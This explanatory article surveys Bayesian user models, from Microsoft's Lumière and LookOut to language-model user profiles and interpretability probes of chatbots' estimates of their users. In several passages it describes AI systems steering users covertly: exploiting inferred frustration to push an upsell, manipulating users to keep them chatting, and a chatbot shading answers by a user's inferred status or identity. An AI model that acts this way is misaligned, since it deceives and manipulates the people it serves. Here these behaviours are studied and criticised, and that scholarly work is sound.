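# Bayesian user models and their use for helping or steering users

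## What a Bayesian user model is, and what counts as helping or steering

A user model is a program's estimate of its user's goals, knowledge, focus of attention, preferences and likely reactions. The model is Bayesian if it holds these estimates as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. In the 1990s, interface researchers built such models to decide when software should offer help and what help to offer.

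When someone opens a menu, closes it, tries another, goes back to the first and then stops moving the mouse, a program that logs these events can infer that the person is probably lost. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a model of this sort for the Start menu of Windows 95, used when someone lingered in the menu or kept returning to it. The model was meant to help users, and the obvious way to use the inference is to show the person where the missing command is. But a company could use the same inference to show an offer for a paid version with simpler menus, on the theory that a frustrated person is more likely to buy than a contented one.

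A mixed-initiative system is an interface in which both the user and the program can start actions on a shared task. *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Horvitz, 2007) gives the example of a flight-booking dialogue in which the program asks which city the traveller wants, and the traveller can break in to add a side trip. Because the program can act without waiting for a command, it uses the user model to estimate when the user would welcome its contribution.

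### Working out what the user wants

A Bayesian probability is a degree of belief. Heckerman (1996), in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, contrasts it with a physical probability, such as the chance that a particular coin lands heads, which is measured by repeated trials. People can have degrees of belief about events that happen only once, such as a particular user wanting help right now. To measure an expert's degree of belief, Heckerman suggests a wheel of fortune with one region shaded. The expert adjusts the region until the wheel seems as likely to stop there as the event is to happen. Nobody can distinguish 0.601 from 0.599 this way, but few decisions depend on so small a difference.

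Three terms describe how a belief changes. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the new evidence. The likelihood is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. With G for the user's goal and E for the evidence, Bayes' rule connects them:

p(G|E) = p(E|G) × p(G) / p(E)

Here p(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, whether or not the user has the goal.

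Let G be "the user wants help" and E be a sudden pause after a spell of activity. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that users want help at 10 of every 100 moments, and that they pause at 60% of those moments and 20% of the others. They then pause at 6 of the 10 moments when they want help and at 18 of the 90 when they don't. They want help at 6 of these 24 pauses, so the posterior probability of G given E is 6/24, or 25%. The pause raises the probability that the user wants help from 10% to 25%, but the odds are still three to one that they don't.

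More evidence updates the probability again. Suppose the program also detects the user searching through several menus, which half of users who want help do, compared with only a tenth of the others. If the two clues are independent given whether the user wants help, the 25% becomes the new prior and the posterior rises to 62.5%.

Pauses can have other causes, such as a phone call. If people who answer the phone stop typing nine times out of ten whether or not they want help, and the phone rings equally often for both groups, then a pause during a call is no evidence that the user wants help, and the estimate should stay at 10%. A program that doesn't account for the phone will wrongly count the pause as evidence. A Bayesian network is useful because it can include these other causes. It is a graph in which each node is a variable, arrows mark direct dependence, and a table gives the probability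 of each variable for every setting of the variables that point to it. In the small network that Horvitz and colleagues draw, the desire for help affects both pauses and menu searching, distraction is another possible cause of pauses, and the user's expertise and the task's difficulty affect how likely the user is to want help. The network can still produce an estimate when some of these variables are unknown, as they usually are with real users.

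Builders of recent dialogue systems often instead give a language model a stored profile of the user or memories of past conversations. Their goal is much the same. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) describes user modelling as keeping a hidden belief about what a user prefers and will do next.

### Beliefs and values

To get from probabilities to a choice of action, decision theory adds utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the standard advice is to take the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists the utility function and the probability function as separate components of the theory.

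In the menu example, where the person has a 62.5% probability of wanting help, the program now has two options. Utility is always relative to someone, so the table lists invented utilities for both the user and the operator, the company that deploys the software.

| Action | User's utility if help is wanted | User's utility if not | Operator's utility if help is wanted | Operator's utility if not |
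|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the missing command | 8 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Show the upgrade offer | −2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |

Under the user's utilities, showing the command has an expected utility of 0.625 × 8 − 0.375 × 2 = 4.25, while showing the offer has −2. Under the operator's utilities, the offer is worth 2.5 and the command 1. At the 10% prior, before the pause and the menu search, the offer was worth only 0.4 to the operator, less than the command. The evidence that strengthened the case for helping the user also made the offer the operator's better option.

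The program's estimate of the user is the same whichever column of utilities it uses, so the capability is equally suited to serving a person and exploiting them.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) proposes that a program should act only when acting has greater expected value for the user than doing nothing. Using the user's utilities is the designer's choice, and the same calculation would work with someone else's. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, start from the commercial case, in which the software's utility reflects its developer's goals. They call one common arrangement trading. For example, a news site works out which articles a reader values and offers those because they earn clicks. Both sides gain, but the site benefits the reader as a means of getting traffic.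 A program can therefore model what a user wants very accurately and still ignore it when the user's interests conflict with the developer's.

The user models that matter for this question estimate a person's goals, attention and reactions. Goals are what the person is trying to get done, such as finding a command or booking a meeting. Attention covers what they are focused on and how much an interruption would disrupt them. Reactions are what they will probably do in response to each thing the program might show or say. Advertising networks constantly estimate reactions. For example, Burr and colleagues describe software that estimates, while a page loads, how likely a user is to click on each of many possible advertisements.

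### Helping and steering

A program helps a user when it chooses actions because they are good by the user's own considered standards. It steers a user when it chooses actions to move the user's beliefs, attention or choices toward a target that isn't based on the user's interests. Both definitions depend on why the program chose an action, so the same message can be either. A prompt to take a break helps if the program chose it because the user wants to work sustainably, and steers if the program chose it because the break screen carries advertising.

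The word "considered" is there because what people do in the moment is a poor guide to what they want. Burr and colleagues point out that a system trained on clicks learns what makes someone click but not why. What is most relevant to the user can differ from what is most clicked, though engineers often treat the two as the same quantity.

Whether a program helps or steers is one matter, and the means it uses is another. Four means need separating:

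- Informing is giving accurate and relevant facts and leaving the user to weigh them.
- Persuading is trying openly to change someone's mind, with reasons and appeals that they can examine and reject.
- Manipulating is changing what someone believes or does by getting around their ability to reason about it, or by impairing that ability.
- Distracting is drawing attention away from what matters for the user's current purpose. It need not change any belief.

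The boundaries are not sharp. A person can manipulate using only true statements, for instance by listing recent plane crashes to keep someone from taking a flight. Distraction is also often a form of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) reviews one philosophical account that includes distraction by treating a pattern of attention as faulty when too much of it goes to something less relevant to the choice at hand. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists patterns of chatbot output that draw users into prolonged, repeated or unintended interaction as a separate category of manipulation.

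Authors also use these terms differently, which matters when comparing results. Burr and colleagues count any influence without deception or coercion as persuasion, including nudges that exploit people's biases. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as a subset of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny.

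The expected-utility formula helps distinguish related terms, since the user also chooses actions by their likely results. Burr and colleagues describe coercion as removing options or attaching conditions to them, as when a viewer cannot skip a promotional video. Deception leaves the options unchanged but distorts the user's estimate of what they will yield, as clickbait does. Long exposure can change the user's beliefs or even the user's utilities, and Burr and colleagues class behavioural addiction as a change in utilities.

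### What makes influence manipulative

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of manipulation by AI and sorted the existing proposals along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Each axis describes something relevant in the upgrade case but has problems as a definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. To check for this incentive, one can draw a causal graph and look for a path from the system's action, through the person's state of mind, to the reward. With the upgrade offer, the path runs from what the screen shows, through the user's frustration, to a sale. The system could therefore earn reward by causing the frustration, for example by making the command hard to find, as well as by waiting for it to arise. However, a system may never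 learn to act on such an incentive, and it may manipulate people by accident even without one.

Intent is meant to separate the accident from the reliable pattern. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they take no position on whether it has a mind. Under one causal test they discuss, the system must have had alternatives, and the chosen action must have been at least as good as any other by the system's own world model and utilities. An auditor could read the answer from a program with a written table like the one above. There is no accepted method for reading it from a language model, whose world model is implicit in its parameters.

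Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. In their account, people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. Recent work on chatbots takes a similar view. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) contrasts a stated intent to help or inform with a hidden intent to upsell or retain the user.

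The philosophical objection is that plenty of manipulation happens in the open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure against any definition of manipulation as covert. One reply is that the intention must be hidden, rather than the influence, but a teenager nagging for a new phone hides neither. The objection seems right, so a chatbot that openly pleads with someone not to log off can still be manipulating them. For user models, though, hidden intention covers much of what is worrying. The person in the menu sees the upgrade offer but doesn't see that the software waited until they were stuck to show it.

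Harm looks like the most important of the four and may be the hardest to use. A natural test is whether the person would have been better off without the influence, but applying it requires knowing how they would have changed anyway. People's views shift without any manipulation, often for the better, so not every change can be treated as damage. Some manipulation even benefits its target. Akbulut and colleagues deal with this by distinguishing two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to deliberate, which they think manipulation always causes. Outcome harm depends on whether the attempt works and whether the result is bad for the person. This distinction is useful in practice because a tester can look for manipulative behaviour before release, while outcomes come later. The EU's AI Act puts more weight on outcomes. Article 5 prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation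 of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

Carroll and colleagues rightly reject counting every intentional influence as manipulation. Software that orders mathematics exercises so that a student learns faster is designed to change what the student believes, and would be useless if it didn't. People can also ask to be influenced. Someone who wants to stop smoking may ask an assistant to argue with them whenever they waver, and the assistant will do this better if it can predict which arguments will move them and at what hour they usually give in. This is persuasion guided by a model of the user's goals and reactions, but it counts as help because the user chose the goal.

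The case is less clear for a smoker who has not decided whether to quit. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) describes a chatbot built to move smokers toward deciding to quit, using a counselling style that draws out their own reasons for change. The designers chose this direction before the user did. Most smokers might well approve on reflection, and Carroll and colleagues raise the possibility of asking people beforehand how they would like to be influenced and afterwards whether they approve of the change. The earlier answer is the safer guide, because a sufficiently good persuader could bring about both the change and the user's approval of it.

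## Inferring what the user is trying to do

Microsoft's Lumière project began in 1993. In January 1994, its researchers showed the company's Office division a first prototype, an assistant for Excel. Horvitz and colleagues describe every stage from detecting a mouse movement to offering help. They also tested whether people could do the same job by watching a user's screen.

### People guessing goals from a screen

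The team and psychologists from Microsoft's usability laboratory ran a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software. Users with different levels of skill worked through a set of Excel tasks. The researchers told them that an experimental help system would track their activity, occasionally guess how best to help, and show its advice on a second monitor. The advice actually came from experts in another room, who could see the user's screen, mouse movements and typing but didn't know what the tasks were. Users and experts thought aloud while the researchers videotaped them.

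The experts could work out what users were trying to do, but they found it hard. They were usually unsure of the user's goal and of whether a particular kind of help would be useful. Sometimes they suddenly recognized the goal after a period of confusion.

Users read the advice carefully and often took it seriously, even though they knew that the system was experimental. When the advice was wrong, many got distracted and started trying out the features it described. The experts took this as confirmation of their predictions and sent more advice in the same wrong direction.

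An expert who advises a user and then infers the user's goal from what they do next may forget that the advice can cause the behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expert thinks there is a 40% chance that a user wants to make a chart. Without advice, 60% of users who want a chart open the chart menu in the next minute, and 5% of the others do. By Bayes' rule, seeing the menu open should then raise the estimate to 89%. After advice about charts, 90% of the first group open the menu, but so do 60% of the others, because they are following the advice. The same observation should now raise the estimate only to 50%, but an expert who ignores the effect of the advice will still arrive at 89%. A program that treats users' responses to its own suggestions as evidence can make the same error, and it may push someone toward a goal they never had and record this as a success.

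The experts improved with practice. They offered advice less readily, phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x") and broke it into small steps. Horvitz and colleagues don't report the number of participants or wrong guesses, so the study shows that this loop happens but not how often.

### From mouse events to an offer of help

Watching the experts also gave the team a list of clues that a user needed help: searching through menus, dwelling on one object, pausing suddenly, undoing the last action, or taking a long route to something that had a shortcut. The content of the document was another clue, but the first systems mostly left it out.

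Excel didn't report any of this. The Excel developers had to make a special version that emitted a stream of raw events, such as a menu visited, a dialog box closed or a row of cells selected. Even this version missed some events, and the researchers had to redefine some of their clues to fit what they could get. To find the clues in the stream, they wrote a pattern-matching language, the Lumière Events Language, with these basic operations:

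| Operation | What it detects |
|---|---|
| Rate(x, t) | How many times event x occurs within t seconds or commands |
| Oneof({x₁, …, xₙ}, t) | At least one of the listed events within t |
| All({x₁, …, xₙ}, t) | Every listed event, in any order, within t |
| Seq(x₁, …, xₙ, t) | The listed events in the order given, within t |
| TightSeq(x₁, …, xₙ, t) | The same, with no other events |
| Dwell(t) | No user action for at least t seconds |

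Designers combined these into "modelled events" such as "menu surfing", "mouse meandering" and "menu jitter". For example, a scroll followed by a Dwell became "paused after scrolling". The language could also scale time to how quickly a person issued commands, because a five-second pause means more from a fast worker than from a slow one.

The modelled events were then fed into a Bayesian network covering about 40 problems people have with Excel. The researchers built the network with experts, who supplied the probabilities. It estimated the probability of each problem and, separately, the probability that the user wanted help at that moment. If the user typed a question, a second Bayesian component that recognised about 600 terms made its own estimate. The system then combined the two estimates by weighted multiplication.

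A user who searched the menus some time ago may have moved on to something else. Modelling how goals depend on earlier goals makes the calculation much heavier, so the team estimated only the current goal and let old evidence fade. For each clue, the experts set a horizon, during which the clue counted in full, and a rate of decay afterwards, which could be a half-life measured in user actions. As the clue decays, its likelihood, p(E|G), moves from the value for a clue that has just occurred to the value for one that hasn't occurred.

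In the example from the previous section, half of the users who want help search through menus and a tenth of the others do, so a fresh search raised the probability of wanting help from 25% to 62.5%. Suppose this clue has no horizon and a half-life of ten actions. Ten actions later, the likelihood for users who don't want help has risen from 10% to 50%, halfway to 90%. For users who do want help it stays at 50%, because they are as likely to search as not. With the two likelihoods equal, the search no longer affects the estimate, which returns to 25% if the other evidence hasn't changed. Much later the estimate settles at about 16%, as if the program had checked for a search and found none.

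Lumière/Excel also kept a competency profile on the computer between sessions. The profile recorded which key tasks the user had completed and which help topics they had read, and the program used this record to adjust the probabilities of the user's needs. Users could also set their own skill level. At the end of a session, the program recommended reading on problems that had repeatedly seemed likely but that the user hadn't looked up.

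When the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold, a small window opened with the most likely topics. In one demonstration, this happened after someone searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused. The user could change the threshold with a "volume control" in the window. If the user ignored the window, it displayed a brief apology and closed, and it didn't return until the most likely topics had changed. Horvitz and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the network, so their paper doesn't show how often these offers were right.

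The Office Assistant, best known for its paper-clip character Clippy, shipped with Office 97 in January 1997. It kept the Bayesian inference about goals and extended it to up to thousands of goals in each application, though in less depth. It also used a lot of information about the current document and view. But it had no persistent user profile and didn't reason about the user's competence. It considered only a few simple, recent actions, and it ignored even those when the user typed a question.

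Microsoft also left out the feature that offered help when the system inferred that the user needed it. The Assistant showed the results of its inference only when the user asked for help. Because the product didn't use Lumière's threshold, Clippy's later notoriety for interrupting people isn't evidence against that threshold.

### A user model written in sentences

Lumière/Excel could recognise only the problems its experts had listed. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) removed this limit by having language models write the user model in plain sentences. Their General User Model, or GUM, is a list of propositions about a person, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system might record with confidence 1.0 that the user has an invitation, and with confidence 0.4 that they need to buy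 or rent a suit.

When the user types or clicks, the program captures the screen and a vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, transcribes it. An audit step tries to block anything the user wouldn't expect the system to record, such as a bank password. A language model then writes a proposition that the evidence suggests and rates its confidence in it. A search step finds earlier propositions on the same subject, and a revision step rewrites them. In one example, "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing" starts with a confidence of 6 out of 10. After the user sends a recipe to a colleague during a meeting, it becomes "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10 out of 10. Each proposition also has its own rate of decay, set by a language model rather than by experts as in Lumière.

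Shaikh and colleagues say that this process can be loosely interpreted as Bayesian updating. However, it uses no tables of conditional probabilities, and the confidence is a number that the language model produces when prompted for one. Nothing ensures that this number follows Bayes' rule, so testing is needed to show whether it works as a probability.

In the first test, 18 people each fed their last 200 emails to the system and judged a sample of its propositions. They marked 76% of the full system's propositions as correct. Two cut-down versions, one without the search step and one without search or revision, were about as accurate, but participants preferred the full system's propositions in side-by-side comparisons. This preference matters because a system can be accurate by producing trivial propositions, such as that the user is using a computer.

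The paper calls the confidences well calibrated, citing a Brier score of 0.17. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. However, a system giving every proposition a confidence of 76% would have scored about 0.18, which is only slightly worse. In a second test, the system watched five people's screens for five days. Participants judged 79% of the propositions correct, but the Brier score was 0.28, and giving every proposition 50% would have scored 0.25. Most of the error in both tests came from too little confidence, and in the email test every proposition with the maximum confidence was correct. Very high confidence was therefore informative, but the confidences overall weren't much use as probabilities.

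The five people in the second test used Gumbo, an assistant that draws on the GUM to make suggestions and carry some of them out. It uses the expected-utility comparison that Horvitz proposed in 1999 to decide when to interrupt. Participants gave a quarter of its suggestions a 6 or 7 out of 7. One participant described a moving plan that took account of their roommate, budget, move-in date and worry about the move. About a fifth of the suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. Two of the five wanted to keep using the system. All five were acquaintances of the authors or acquaintances of acquaintances, and one said they would never have installed it otherwise.

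Participants confirmed, among other propositions, that one of them was unhappy with their job and that another might be under stress from unread email. Shaikh and colleagues name persuasion, advertising and surveillance as risks and strongly recommend keeping GUMs on users' own computers or personal infrastructure. Outsiders can also influence a GUM's contents. One participant's GUM treated a phishing email as evidence of their interests and recorded a false proposition with fairly high confidence.

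Explicit Bayesian networks are still in use where the task is narrow. *SNAPE-PM*, by Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp (2025), is a program that explains the board game Quarto and adapts to the listener. Its network has four hidden variables: the listener's expertise, cognitive load, attentiveness and cooperativeness. Each can be low, medium or high. The evidence comes from clicks on positive or negative smileys, typed questions, typing speed and deletions. After each exchange the program updates its estimate. For expertise, the standard calculation for a network of this kind is

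bₜ(e) ∝ p(feedbackₜ | e) × Σ p(e | e′) × bₜ₋₁(e′)

where bₜ(e) is the probability of expertise level e at step t, and the sum runs over the possible levels e′ at the previous step. The term p(e | e′) allows the listener's state to change between steps. This is the dependence over time that Lumière/Excel avoided by letting its evidence decay.

The estimates affect both what the program says and how it says it. A listener with high expertise gets more comparisons with games such as chess, while a novice gets more plain statements and repetition. The program sets the amount of new information to 5 × (1 − estimated load). At a load of 0.6, the amount is 2, which allows either two simple facts or one harder one.

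Robrecht and colleagues ran 140 conversations with each of five simulated listeners. Explanations took about 135 steps on average for the quickest listener and about 482 for the slowest. This shows that the program adapts as its designers intended, but it can't show that the program estimates expertise correctly. The simulated listeners had no actual expertise, only probabilities of giving each kind of feedback.

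### What chatbots store and what they infer

A chatbot can get information about its user from the conversation itself and from text that the surrounding software has stored, such as account details and memories of earlier sessions. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, puts the user's account email address into the text that the model reads and can keep memory files of facts about the user (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, *user awareness in frontier models*).

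Researchers tested how a user's identity affects Claude by giving it 280 user identities and four kinds of task where identity shouldn't matter, such as grading an answer or estimating its chance of solving a hard problem. Claude's reported confidence that it would act as it had said was an average of 1.4 percentage points lower for famous people in AI than for ordinary users, and 5 points lower for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. Claude's responses to her borderline requests were also 7.3 points less likely to show suspicion. Its written reasoning mentioned the user's identity in under 1% of trials.

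These effects are mostly small, and very few users resemble the people they concern. Still, they show that a line of stored text can change answers to unrelated questions. Users who read the memory file can't tell from it how it changes the answers they get.

A model can infer a good deal about a user from the current conversation, even without memory of earlier ones. *Language Models Model Us*, a project from the winter of 2023–24, found that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model long since surpassed by newer ones, could accurately infer demographic information about people from their essays. Zhong and colleagues note that today's models can identify some individual authors by their writing style alone.

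Researchers can ask a chatbot what it has inferred about a user, but its description of how it reached an answer may be unreliable. Several groups have therefore looked for the model's estimate of the user in its internal workings.

### Reading the estimate inside a language model

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. If a probe can predict from the activations whether a user is a teenager, for example, the activations contain information about the user's age, but the model may not use it.

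Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Meta's open model LLaMa2Chat-13B. They couldn't find a suitable collection of conversations with labelled users, so they had language models write 13,900, playing users with assigned attributes. At the end of each conversation they added "I think the age of this user is" (or the same words with another attribute) and read the activations at the last word. The probes identified the attribute correctly in 94% to 98% of conversations held back from training.

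To test whether the estimate affects what the chatbot says, the researchers edited it by shifting the activations in ten of the layers in the direction that a probe associated with, for example, high socioeconomic status. They did this for 30 questions per attribute and asked GPT-4 to match each pair of answers with the edits behind them. GPT-4 was correct for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute. These edits used a second set of probes, trained on activations at the end of the user's message. The probes that were best at reading an attribute were slightly worse at changing the answers, with success rates of 80% to 93%.

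Some of the changes were substantial. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. An ordinary user would have had no way of noticing that the edit had changed what the chatbot presented as fact.

The group then built TalkTuner, a chat window with a dashboard that shows the four estimates as the conversation goes on and lets the user change them. Nineteen people used it to get advice on an outfit for a party, a trip itinerary and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

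The 78% figure is weak evidence that the model estimates its users accurately, because a dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right more than 80% of the time. All 19 participants were adults with at least a college degree, nearly all were under 35, and 11 were women. The study is better evidence about how people react to such a display.

Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had a user model or that it was so accurate, and five found it uncomfortable to see. Three worried that advertisers might use the information, but most participants wanted to see the estimates and be able to change them. The controls also exposed biases. When one man who had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender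 to male. The dashboard could be informative even when it was wrong. One man saw that it listed him as female, which explained why the chatbot was recommending dresses to him.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, cast doubt on the probe results by predicting the same attributes without looking inside the model. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversations scored between 92% and 98%, about as well as the probes. The language models had written the conversations to reveal the attribute, so the wording was enough to identify it. Chen and colleagues had argued that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text, because accuracy rose in the later layers. That argument is weak, given that a text classifier did about equally well. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal estimate of the user.

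This criticism doesn't apply to the editing results, since they don't depend on how accurate the probes are. They show that editing the chatbot's activations along these directions changes its answers, but not that an ordinary conversation moves the activations along the same directions.

Wording can also mislead a probe. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examined a model's activations for written profiles of 1,500 users, each labelled with the genre they had reviewed most. The profiles formed neat groups, but these reflected the profiles' language rather than what people liked. A probe found the right genre only 44.9% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing "romance".

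In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used real conversations and a large set of adversarial prompts instead of invented users. They asked the language model multiple-choice questions about the person who had written each one and used its answers as labels, so the aim was to recover what the model had inferred, right or wrong. They then compressed the activations from each conversation into 128 numbers and inserted these into a second copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation. They trained the compression until the second copy gave the same answers about the user as the first.

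They tested this on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Probes trained on conversations where the user states an attribute or drops a stereotyped hint scored almost perfectly on other conversations of that kind. On natural conversations, they scored only about 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect and every possible answer counts equally, while probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7. Any probe trained on artificial users, including TalkTuner's, may therefore do worse on natural conversations.

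Editing the 128 numbers was also more effective than editing the activations directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed 78% of the model's answers about the user to the intended value, compared with 21% for direct edits and 13% for random ones. Editing the numbers also affected the model's behaviour, including how often it refused harmful requests. But changing one attribute changed the model's answers about the others 37% of the time on average, so trying to correct its estimate of a user's income might alter its estimate of their education or politics too.

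All of these probes need a list of attributes in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't. It trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Some of the descriptions mention traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that nobody had asked about.

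A bad estimate of who the user is can distort a model's replies. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Korean or another language to a message entirely in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user was a native speaker of that language. In the Russian case, the message mentioned vodka, but the idea appeared before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

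The descriptions can't be taken literally, though, because they often include false details about the text the model is reading, such as quotations that aren't in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than specifics, give more weight to claims that recur over several words, and check important findings by other means. In the language case, they could confirm the diagnosis with the training data, but a user wondering why a chatbot suggested a cheaper hotel has no such data to check.

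### Separate models and mixed ones

Lumière's user model was a separate component. Its developers could look up the problems it covered, watch a bar chart of each problem's probability change as someone worked, and trace a wrong guess to a particular clue or number. They could then correct that number without changing the rest of Excel. An outside auditor with access to the program could have done the same.

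A language model has no separate component for modeling the user. The activations that carry information about the user also carry information about the topic, the grammar and the plan for the next sentence, and the same layers process all of it. A probe reads only the attribute it was trained on. The leakage that Holmov and colleagues measured shows how hard it is to change one estimate without changing the others. An auditor who wanted to find out what a commercial chatbot has inferred about its users would need access to its activations, which normally only the company has.

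People can read, edit and delete the propositions in a general user model (GUM), but a language model writes them and another program's language model may interpret them. If a user deletes the proposition that they are unhappy at work, the system may infer it again from the next screenshot. Similarly, deleting a chatbot's memory file removes the stored text, but the model can work out much of it again from the next few messages.

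## Deciding whether to act, and whose utility decides

However a program estimates what the user wants, it still has to decide whether the estimate is strong enough to act on. Gumbo's rule for this comes from LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook that Horvitz described in 1999. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or make an appointment because of it. It then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead.

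When LookOut acted, it found a date and time in the message, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct. If it couldn't work out a specific time, it showed the most relevant day, week or month instead. Even a wrong guess usually left the user near the right page of the calendar, so mistakes took less effort to fix. Users who didn't want a calendar still had to close the window.

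### The threshold for acting

LookOut's estimate came from a text classifier rather than a Bayesian network. The classifier, a linear support vector machine, added up weights for the features of a text, and LookOut turned the result into a probability. The classifier was first trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. The output is p(G|E), or p for short, where G is the goal of scheduling and E is the text of the message.

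Training a classifier on an even split can make its probabilities too high. If only a tenth of the emails in a real inbox concern scheduling, and no one corrects for the difference, a message that the classifier rates at 50% has about a 10% chance of being about scheduling. Horvitz mentions no correction and doesn't report how accurate the classifier was.

The program either acts (A) or doesn't (¬A), and the user either has the goal (G) or doesn't (¬G). That makes four outcomes, and each gets a utility between 0 and 1. These are invented numbers for one user:

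| | User wants to schedule | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Program acts | u(A,G) = 1 | u(A,¬G) = 0.3 |
| Program waits | u(¬A,G) = 0.4 | u(¬A,¬G) = 0.9 |

The expected utilities of the two choices are

Acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

Waiting: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

On a graph with p along the bottom, each is a straight line. The lines cross at the threshold probability, p*, where acting and waiting are equally good. Setting them equal and collecting terms gives

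p* × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p*) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The bracket on the left is the benefit of acting when the user wants it, and the bracket on the right is the cost of acting when they don't. Solving for p* gives

p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / {[u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)]}

The threshold p* is the harm of an unwanted action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a wanted one. For this user, the harm and the benefit are both 0.6, so p* is 0.5. If an unwanted calendar were nine times as bad as a wanted one is good, the program should act only when the probability that the user wants it is above 90%.

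The utilities can change from moment to moment. Horvitz points out that an unwanted window bothers someone more when they are concentrating on another task, which lowers u(A,¬G) and raises the threshold. A larger screen has the opposite effect, because the window covers less of the user's work. Being in a hurry lowers u(¬A,G), the value of getting no help when it is wanted, which also lowers the threshold.

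*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao et al., 2026) extends this comparison to assistants built on language models. It includes the option to act later, with more evidence, in the value of waiting. It also points out that the probability that a user needs help usually isn't enough to decide whether to act. Two users may be equally likely to want help, but if the assistant has a good suggestion for one and a poor one for the other, it should offer a suggestion only to the first.

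### Asking first

LookOut could also ask whether the user wanted to schedule something. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud and listened for answers such as "yes" or "go away". If the user didn't answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Asking adds two utilities, u(D,G) and u(D,¬G), where D stands for dialogue. A question usually bothers people less than an unwanted calendar, but someone who wants the calendar would rather have it straight away.

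Suppose the user assigns a utility of 0.85 to being asked if they want to schedule and 0.75 if they don't. Two thresholds then replace the single one at p = 0.5. The program should wait when p is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75. At p = 0.3, for example, asking has an expected utility of 0.78, compared with 0.75 for waiting and 0.51 for acting.

Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that a threshold set directly still implies something about the underlying utilities.

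### Learning from what the user does next

LookOut kept collecting training examples as people worked. If the user opened the calendar or a scheduling tool within a set time of a message, LookOut saved the message as relevant to scheduling. Users could choose when it retrained on these examples.

This rule avoids a problem that Tang and colleagues call selective feedback. An assistant that learns only from whether people accept its offers learns nothing when it stays silent, so it never discovers the people it should have helped. LookOut could identify these people because they opened the calendar themselves.

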